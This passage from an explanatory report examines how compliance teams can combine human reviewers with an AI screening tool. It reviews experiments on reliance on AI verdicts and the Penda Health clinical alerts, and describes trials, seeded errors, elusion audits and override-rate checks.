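| People judge everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |
| People judge everything and see the exact estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| People judge everything and see one of three rough estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
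| Software decides confident cases; people see the estimate for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |
| Software decides confident cases; people judge the rest without the AI | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |

(The last column averages over all statements and counts automated ones as zero seconds. Software deciding everything would have been right 73.3% of the time.)

Every prediction was within 1.6 points of the result. The largest error was for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because the statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for people.

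Showing people an estimate for every statement made them more accurate but saved less than four seconds per statement. Nearly all the time savings came from statements that nobody read. For the statements people still reviewed, seeing the estimate raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. A company with a similar tool might send uncertain items to reviewers without showing them the tool's verdict. It would lose little accuracy, and reviewers would be less likely to make the same mistakes as the tool and each other.

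### Participants trusted themselves too much

Participants relied too little on the AI. When its estimate was close to 0% or 100%, they were right less often than if they had followed it, mainly because they were overconfident in their own research. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The team estimates that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their undue distrust of the AI would add only 0.1.

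Professionals may differ. An earlier study by Agarwal and colleagues found the reverse among radiologists, who judged their own information fairly accurately but gave the AI's too little weight. Compliance reviewers could have either problem. They need to see the tool's track record if they distrust a good tool, and their own if they are overconfident.

Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement with an estimate of 100% than on one with an estimate of 50%. They still gave too much weight to what they found.

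This is consistent with the evidence that people follow wrong verdicts, because *V* averages over cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. A group can reject too many correct verdicts and still accept many wrong ones.

### When a missed breach costs more

A compliance team needs to change the experiment's rule before using it, because breaches are rare and missing one is usually worse than stopping a compliant item. Suppose 5% of items contain a breach, and reviewers catch 70% of breaches but wrongly stop 10% of compliant items. Reviewers are then right 89% of the time. A tool that gives every item a 95% chance of complying can't tell breaches from compliant items, but it is perfectly calibrated and would be right 95% of the time by releasing everything. Because 95% is higher than 89%, the rule would automate every decision and release all the breaches.

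The method allows a designer to weigh some mistakes more heavily than others. If a missed breach costs *k* times as much as a needless stop, the cost per item of releasing everything is 0.05*k*. The cost with reviewers is 0.015*k* + 0.095, so they do better once *k* is above about 2.7. At *k* = 20, the company should release an item unread only if its chance of containing a breach is below about 0.7%. (These figures are invented and leave out the cost of reviewers' time, which would raise the threshold a little.)

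Setting the threshold therefore requires a judgement about harm, which accuracy tests can't provide. The threshold should also differ between types of breach, because *k* differs between them. It is only as reliable as the tool's calibration. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated their tool on about 42,000 statements with known answers, which few compliance teams could match.

The team also used *V* to predict how accurate judgments would be with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. The model alone was right on 86.4% of 5,000 statements. Leaving people the 14% of cases where they were predicted to do better would raise accuracy only to 86.7%, and having people judge every statement with the model's help would lower it to 83.0%. These predictions assume people would respond to the new model as they did to the old one in 2024. When the team checked 20 of the new model's apparent mistakes,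 the answer key was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

The participants were amateurs, which may be why human review appears to add almost nothing in those figures. Without help they were right 68.9% of the time, barely more than the 65% they would have scored by calling every statement true. A trained reviewer with the drug's label and the trial report should add more, which would narrow the range of cases worth automating.

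### Judging before seeing the verdict

Where the rules require a person to approve every item, the company has to improve the second check instead. One option is for reviewers to record their own decision before they see the tool's, so that a missing flag can't influence their first reading. But they can still change their minds afterwards, and participants in the Milan mammography experiment followed wrong advice almost as often when they saw it after making their own assessment.

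*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) examines that later step at two clinics in Nigeria. There, 21 health workers wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients, read a language model's feedback and then revised the plan if they wished. A physician examined the same patients independently and, for most of them, compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

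The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. They overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful, but the physicians saw little or no improvement. The model made nearly four recommendations per patient, and the workers followed about a third of them. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that would bring their plan closer to the physician's.

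Writing down a judgement first didn't enable these workers to tell good advice from bad. It might still have helped a little, but the study couldn't test this because it had no comparison group that saw the advice at the start. The workers also had less training than physicians, so many may have lacked the knowledge to evaluate the advice.

Academic doctors who read only the written notes rated the revised plans more favourably. A compliance team could be misled in the same way if it judged a tool by how thorough the reviewers' written reasons looked.

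Judging first also loses most of the possible time savings, because the reviewer has to complete a full review and then consider the tool's findings. But the company gets a record of each unaided decision, so it can see how often the tool's verdict changed a reviewer's mind, and in which direction. It couldn't measure this if reviewers saw the verdict from the start.

### Showing the passage and the rule

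A tool can also show the sentence it flagged and the rule that the sentence may break. This should help reviewers dismiss wrong flags faster, because they can compare the two. It helps less with omission errors, because a cleared item has no suspect sentence to show, and neither does an advertisement that leaves out a risk. The tool could list the rules it checked, but reviewers might take a long list as further reassurance.

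The nearest direct test is *Check the box!* (2023), the hiring study with 93 participants that Romeo and Conti reviewed. Researchers at the University of Graz asked participants to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated the applicants. Some participants saw one overall score for each applicant, while others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Both groups could open further pages with the details behind the ratings.

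For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, and participants could find these errors only on the detailed pages. Participants who saw three ratings chose an average of 4.28 suitable applicants out of five for the first job and 4.43 for the second, compared with 4.17 and 4.26 for those who saw one score. Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants who saw three ratings spent 75 seconds longer on the overview page for the first job and 43 seconds longer for the second, with no clear difference between the groups in how much they checked elsewhere.

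This is weak evidence against showing reviewers the passage and the rule, because the three ratings are still verdicts, and a reviewer can't check a rating for "personality" the way they can check a quoted claim. The cancer-record reviewers described earlier saw excerpts and did well, but nobody tested them with the verdict alone.

Quoted evidence also has to be real, and Möller's software couldn't find thousands of its quotations in the saved pages.

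### Warnings and reminders

*Check the box!* also tested different instructions given to people before they started. One group was told that similar systems had made errors and was told to check all the relevant information. A second was told that data protection law made them responsible for checking the assessment, and that they would have to explain their choices. A control group received only basic instructions.

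| Average result | Control | Warned of errors | Reminded of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of decision quality, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning made people check more and feel significantly better about their choices, but they didn't choose significantly better applicants. The reminder of responsibility had no clear effect on anything the researchers measured except how responsible people felt.

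The task may have been too easy to reveal an improvement, since every group chose more than four of the five suitable applicants. Most participants were students, and nobody's career depended on the result. In earlier flight simulations cited in the paper, people made fewer such errors when researchers held them responsible for their overall performance. People who had seen a system fail during training also checked it more afterwards.

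Later evidence gives little reason to rely on a warning alone. Abaluck and colleagues trained their health workers to treat the model's feedback as possibly flawed and adopt only what they agreed with, but the workers still barely filtered it. Watching the AI fail three times in a row made little difference to how many wrong values Beck's participants accepted. After a general warning, people know that errors exist but not where to look. A more specific warning, such as "this tool often misses omitted risks", might work better, though none of these studies tested that.

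Warnings add little time to a review. Reading one takes less than a minute, and in the second hiring task the warned group spent only 17 seconds longer than the control group on the most detailed pages. Warnings could add more time in compliance, where checking a claim may mean reading a trial report.

### Green, yellow and red at Penda Health

Most of these experiments were short. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, used a screening tool in daily work and varied how it introduced the tool. OpenAI made the GPT-4o model that the tool used, funded the study and supplied several of its authors.

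The tool, AI Consult, checked a clinician's entries as they typed up a visit. A green tick meant no concerns. A yellow bell meant a moderate concern, which the clinician could open or ignore. Red meant a safety problem and opened a window that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, though they could still leave the entry unchanged.

Penda first set the threshold for red alerts too low, so they kept appearing when notes lacked parts of the patient's history that clinicians didn't usually record. The alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinics' whole way of working. Penda made the threshold more lenient for missing history and kept it strict for missing vital signs.

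Penda then gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. For the others, the software ran in the background and recorded the alerts it would have shown. Penda could therefore compare how many visits in each group ended with an unresolved red alert.

At first, the rate of unresolved alerts was about the same for clinicians with and without the tool, at 35–40%. Many clinicians with the tool were evidently not seeing the alerts or not acting on them. Penda made the software faster and more reliable, appointed colleagues to coach others, and told each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

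| Reduction in errors with the tool | First month | After active rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool judged the errors by reading the visit notes. The first month's reductions could be due to chance, but the later ones were statistically significant. Because the software and the coaching improved at around the same time, the study can't show which mattered more.

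Clinicians with the tool took longer, at a median of 16.4 minutes per visit compared with 13.0 without it. They avoided one treatment error in every 14 visits, so each error avoided took very roughly 48 extra minutes of work. They also learned from the alerts, as the share of visits that triggered a red alert on the first check fell from 45% to 35%. A company would hope for the same effect from a pre-check for authors.

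The physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits whose treatment entries ended on red, 54% of those that ended on yellow and 34% of those that ended on green. These rates are uncertain because pairs of physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Still, the colours were useful for deciding which visits to check first, but releasing every green visit without review would have been a bad idea.

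A later randomised trial had less encouraging results. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, compared 9,347 patients of clinicians with and without AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After statistical adjustment, the result favoured the tool but was compatible with anything from a sizeable benefit to a small harm. The median visit took 11 minutes in both groups, without the extra time seen earlier.

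NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre involved in the trial, gave its 2026 news item a more positive headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Experts did rate the written diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly when clinicians had the tool. As in Nigeria, the clearest improvement was in the records.

The trial's experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20%, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 72%. Like the fact-checkers, these clinicians seem to have trusted the tool too little.

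Penda's method of coaching people to resolve red alerts makes sense when 92% of the advice is good. It could do harm in a compliance team where only one flag in five is correct, as in the earlier example of 1,000 items. Ranking reviewers there by how many flags they left unresolved would push them to block compliant advertisements. A company should measure the precision of its flags before it rewards anyone for acting on them.

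### The arrangements compared

In the table, E marks entries based on experiments and I marks entries based on inference. None of the experiments involved compliance reviewers.

| Arrangement | Workload | Missed breaches | False escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on every cleared item | Falls most when false alarms are rare (I) | The company releases all the tool's misses (I) | Limited to items the tool wrongly flags (I) |
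| Software decides only its most confident cases | 59–67% less time than people alone (E) | Depends on the threshold; many if the company sets it by accuracy alone (I) | Confident false alarms stop sound items unless authors can appeal (I) |
| Second check with a verdict on every item | 8% less time in fact-checking (E) | More among breaches the tool doesn't flag (E) | No increase in mammography, but likely if flags are hard to dismiss (E, I) |
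| Own judgement first | Full review plus a second look (I) | Little or no reduction (E) | Little or no reduction (E) |
| Passage and rule shown | Less time per wrong flag if the quotation is accurate (I) | Little help when the tool flags nothing (I) | Probably fewer (I) |
| Warning about errors | More checking (E) | No clear change (E) | No clear change (E) |
| Reminder of responsibility | No clear change (E) | No clear change (E) | No clear change (E) |
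| Colour levels with active coaching | 26% longer visits in one study, no increase in the next (E) | Fewer treatment errors, but no clear change in treatment failure (E) | More if reviewers feel pressure to resolve wrong flags (I) |

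## How can a compliance team test its own screening?

A team of ten reviewers can find out in about three months whether its tool saves time and whether the tool leads reviewers to miss many more breaches. The team has to choose at random which items reviewers see with the tool's verdict, and it needs some items with known answers. The team will find it hardest to measure what happens to breaches that the tool clears, because a good tool clears so few breaches that random checks seldom find one.

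### A trial with ten reviewers

Suppose the team takes 540 ordinary submissions and adds 60 that it has seeded with errors. Two reviewers judge each item separately. For a randomly chosen half of the items, both reviewers see the tool's verdict. For the other half, the software stores its verdict without showing it. At 20 minutes per review, the trial takes 400 hours, or 40 hours each for ten reviewers. A little over half of that time is extra work if one person would normally have checked each submission.

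Every reviewer works both with and without the verdict, which avoids the problem with the two pairs who read cancer records. The organiser should also randomise each type of material separately, so that one half doesn't get most of the difficult launches.

Three senior specialists who aren't among the ten supply the reference decisions. They see each item as the author submitted it, with the label and references, but not the tool's verdict or the reviewers' decisions. To save time, they can judge every ordinary item that the tool or a reviewer flagged and only a random sample of the rest, as long as the analysis gives the sampled items more weight. The organiser should shuffle these items together because, as Grossman and Cormack (2020) warn in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, knowing which pile a document came from influences even well-motivated experts.

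In electronic discovery, teams search a company's files for documents that the other side in a lawsuit is entitled to see. Grossman and Cormack report that a second competent team will mark at most about 70% of the documents that the first team marked as relevant. If compliance specialists disagree as often, even excellent reviewers will score only about 70% against the panel. The compliance team should therefore compare reviewers who saw the verdict with those who didn't, rather than with a perfect score.

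| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Minutes per item | Review time up to the final decision, plus the author's rework and colleagues' time on escalations |
| Sensitivity | Share of breaches that reviewers stop, separately for breaches the tool flags and breaches it clears |
| False escalations | Compliant items that reviewers stop or pass to someone else, per 100 compliant items |
| Agreement | Cohen's kappa and the number of items both reviewers get wrong, since shared mistakes also raise agreement |
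| Overrides | Share of flags and share of clearances that reviewers reject, reported separately |

Before the trial starts, the team should write down these measures and the results that would make it keep or drop the tool. Otherwise a company that has already paid for the tool can pick whichever measure improved. ICO's *Human review*, audit guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, calls for a documented test plan with the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. The guidance concerns AI decisions about people, but it applies equally well to advertisements.

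A trial of this size can detect only large changes in sensitivity. If 5% of the ordinary items contain a breach, reviewers will judge a breach about 87 times with the verdict and 87 times without it. The margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, and somewhat wider if the two reviewers of an item tend to miss the same things. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 650 breach reviews in each half. Review times are much easier to compare because all 1,200 reviews contribute.

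### Before and after the tool arrived

Unlike random assignment, comparing the months before and after a tool was installed also picks up everything else that changed. Suppose complex pieces take 35 minutes to review and simple ones take 10. In a quarter with a product launch, 40% of items are complex and the average review takes 20 minutes. In the next quarter only 10% are complex, and the average falls to 12.5 minutes. If the tool was installed between the two quarters, it would appear to have cut review time by 38% even if it had no effect.

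Companies also tend to buy tools after a bad period, when the next few months would probably have been better anyway. New software often comes with training and a better interface, either of which could improve results without the screening. Under a gate, recorded breaches can fall simply because nobody reads the cleared items. Penda Health's clinics avoided most of these problems by assigning their tool at random.

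A company that already uses its tool on everything can still run the trial by hiding the tool's verdict from reviewers on a random half of items. Reviewers may be out of practice at working without the verdict, so they could do worse on those items than they would have before the company adopted the tool, which would make the tool look better than it is.

### Auditing cleared items

Under a gate, a team can learn what the tool misses in ordinary material only by having someone read a random sample of cleared items. If a share *p* of all cleared items are breaches, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones contain none is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so if auditors check 300 items and find no breach, the true rate may still be about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule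 of three" to doctors who read reports of operations without complications.

Grossman and Cormack give a slightly higher limit of 0.23% after 1,600 clean documents, compared with 0.19% under the rule of three. They use a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end instead of 5%.

Both limits assume that the auditor notices every breach. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thorough the search was. If auditors catch only 70% of breaches, 300 apparently clean items are compatible with a true rate of 1.4%.

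The tool in the earlier example of 1,000 items clears about 762, of which 2.5 contain a breach, a rate of 0.33%. An audit of 300 cleared items would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding no breaches. Auditors would have to check about 910 cleared items for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The tool clears that many from nearly 1,200 submissions, so the audit would use up all the reading time the tool had saved on them.

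A low breach rate among cleared items is also weak evidence that the tool works well. E-discovery specialists call this rate *elusion*. If 1% of documents are relevant and the software selects none of them, elusion is only 1%, yet Grossman and Cormack say people commonly offer low elusion as proof of a good search. The team has to compare the number of breaches among cleared items with the number the tool flagged. Suppose 5% of items contain a breach and the tool has flagged 47 or 48 breaches per 1,000 items. After 300 clean checks, its sensitivity could still be as low as 86%. If only 1% of items contain a breach, sensitivity could be as low as about 55% after the same audit.

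An elusion test checks only the documents that a review excluded. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS (an association of e-discovery specialists), says these tests are popular partly because randomly sampling the whole collection becomes burdensome when relevant documents are rare. But it also warns that they can overestimate how many relevant documents the review found. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (2024) reports that an elusion test recommended by one software provider gave "inconsistent and improbably high" estimates.

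American courts have ordered a better procedure. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois required companies that used software to sample 500 documents that their review had marked as relevant, 500 that human reviewers had rejected and 2,000 that the software had excluded. A lawyer who knew the case then judged all 3,000 in a single mixed set, without knowing where each had come from. (Grossman was the court's special master and signed the order, so it isn't independent support for her chapter.)

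The next table shows this design applied to a year of 10,000 items under the gate from the earlier example, assuming that reviewers catch 70% of flagged breaches and wrongly stop 10% of false alarms.

| What happened to the item | Items | Breaches among them | Sample | Breaches expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and stopped | 523 | 333 | 500 | 318 |
| Flagged but released by a reviewer | 1,852 | 142 | 500 | 38 |
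| Cleared and released unread | 7,625 | 25 | 2,000 | 7 |

The company publishes 167 breaches, and 142 of them are in items the tool had flagged. An audit of only cleared items would miss those 142.

At 20 minutes per item, 3,000 checks would take 1,000 hours, so most compliance teams would need smaller samples. They could also choose some sample sizes after checking an initial sample. In *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia let the parties set the size of a larger sample, up to 2,500, after an expert had judged a sample of 300. The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023) includes a guide to choosing sample sizes, with worked examples.

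Under both court orders, an estimate that the review found 70–80% of relevant documents is consistent with an adequate review but does not prove the review was adequate. The nature of the missed documents also matters, and a compliance team should likewise consider how serious its missed breaches are.

### Placing known breaches in the queue

Seeded errors let a compliance team test its screening without searching hundreds of cleared items for one breach. They are also the practical way to test whether reviewers doing a second check catch what the tool has missed.

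*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a method for testing AI judgment in science that also suits compliance screening. The method starts with a verified item and introduces one known change. The person running the test could take an approved advertisement and remove a warning, or delete the absolute risk given alongside a relative risk. Someone else should confirm that the new version breaks a rule and that the original didn't.

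The changes should come from past breaches, regulators' rulings and near misses. If the organiser takes them from the list of things the tool checks, the tool will do better than it does on real material. Seeded items also need ordinary item codes, working references and a plausible author. They should be rare, because reviewers who see a breach every few items will look harder than usual. In the trial, the 60 seeded errors raise the share of items with a breach from 5% to about 15%, so reviewers may do better than they would in normal work. After the trial, the team could continue with perhaps one seeded item in 100.

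The organiser should tell reviewers that some items contain seeded errors, but not which items. The approval system must block the release of these items even if everyone approves them, and a medicines company should withdraw them before anyone signs a certificate.

About half of the seeded errors should be ones that the tool clears. In the trial, that gives 30 reviews of such items with the tool's verdict and 30 without it, probably enough to reveal a drop as large as the 32 points in the mammography experiment. But if the tool misses only 5% of breaches, the organiser would have to try about 600 changes to find 30 that it clears. Concentrating on types of error the tool handles badly, such as omitted risks, is quicker. The organiser could also replace some correct flags with false clearances, much as the researchers in Milan altered the AI's grades. These clearances must be believable,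 because a tool that appears to miss an obvious error will make reviewers suspicious for the rest of the trial.

The final calculation has to allow for the test's deliberate mix of errors that the tool flags and errors that it clears. Suppose reviewers who see the tool's verdict catch 85% of the seeded errors it flags and 40% of those it clears, while reviewers who don't see the verdict catch 70% of both. If the tool flags 95% of breaches in ordinary work, the catch rate for reviewers who see the verdict is 0.95 × 85% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 83%. A simple average of 85% and 40% would give 62.5%, which would wrongly make the tool look harmful.

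*Known Good, Known Bad* compares neutral conditions with an explicit request to audit. A compliance team could give reviewers some seeded items in their normal queue and comparable ones in a batch they know contains errors. If reviewers catch 40% in the normal queue and 80% in the batch, they know the rules but are short of time or attention. If they catch 40% in both, they probably need training.

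### Reading the override rate

An override is a reviewer's decision that goes against the tool's verdict. Override rates are easy to collect because the software records both decisions, but a low rate can mean that the tool is good or that the reviewer is inattentive. Suppose a reviewer overrules 1% of verdicts. If the tool catches 95% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of compliant items, that rate is about right, since only 12 verdicts in 1,000 are wrong. The tool in the example wrongly flags 20% of compliant items, so about 192 verdicts in 1,000 are wrong, and the reviewer must be accepting nearly all of them.

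*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses human control of automated software work, therefore recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. That would expose the reviewer who overrules 1% of the example tool's verdicts, but it can't identify every inattentive reviewer. The table shows four invented reviewers who each review the same 1,000 items with the tool.

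| Reviewer | Override rate | Compliant items stopped | Breaches released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every item correctly | 19.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Judges flagged items correctly and never reads cleared ones | 19.0% | 0 | 2.5 |
| Dismisses every flag and never reads cleared items | 23.8% | 0 | 50 |
| Accepts every verdict | 0% | 190 | 2.5 |

The worst reviewer has the highest override rate. The two who judge flagged items correctly have almost the same rate, although one of them ignores three quarters of the material. Separating overruled flags from overruled clearances helps only a little, because even a perfect reviewer overrules just two or three clearances in 1,000 items. To tell these two reviewers apart, the team needs items on which the tool is known to be wrong, and it can get enough of them by seeding.

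Seeded-error results are more reliable for a team than for one person. A reviewer who catches 3 of 12 seeded errors that the tool cleared scores 25%, but their true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%, so the score is too imprecise to justify disciplining anyone.

Some guidance asks for evidence that reviewers paid attention when they agreed with the machine. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) says that monitoring should identify reviewers who routinely agree and can't show that they assessed the output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements and requiring a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Requiring a reason either way would at least remove the advantage a one-click approval has over an escalation. But people can write a convincing reason for a decision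 they barely considered, so good reasons can't replace a test with known errors.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests checking whether reviewers could change outcomes. A compliance team can do this by tracking each override through to the final decision. If senior staff reverse most of a reviewer's correct escalations, the reviewer will probably stop making them, and the falling override rate will look like growing confidence in the tool.

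### Testing again after a change

A trial result applies only to the version of the tool, the set of rules and the products that were tested. The company should keep a library of past items and seeded errors with known answers, and not share it with the vendor, who could tune the tool to it. When the vendor changes the model or its instructions, the company can run the old and new versions on the library before any reviewer uses the new one.

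Items whose verdict has changed deserve the most attention. Similarly, EDRM, which publishes guidance on e-discovery, recommends that lawyers revising their search terms sample the documents that the old terms found and the new ones drop. If 40 of 1,000 stored items move from flagged to cleared, reading all 40 takes about 13 hours. A language model's verdicts can also differ between identical runs, so the company should run the old version twice to see how many verdicts change without an update.

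A rule change will make some answers in the library out of date, so the panel has to judge the affected items again and the organiser needs new seeded errors that break the new rule. A new product's claims and risks may not resemble anything in the library, so the safest course is to have people read everything for that product until the team has tested the tool on it. If a test result falls below the tolerance in the written plan, the ICO suggests returning to manual review.

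These software tests show only whether the tool has changed. Reviewers may also respond differently to a new version, particularly if it makes fewer mistakes and they start to trust it more. The team therefore has to keep seeding errors into the live queue and, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends, periodically test how many errors reviewers catch without the tool's help. Otherwise the team won't notice if reviewers gradually lose the ability to catch errors on their own.
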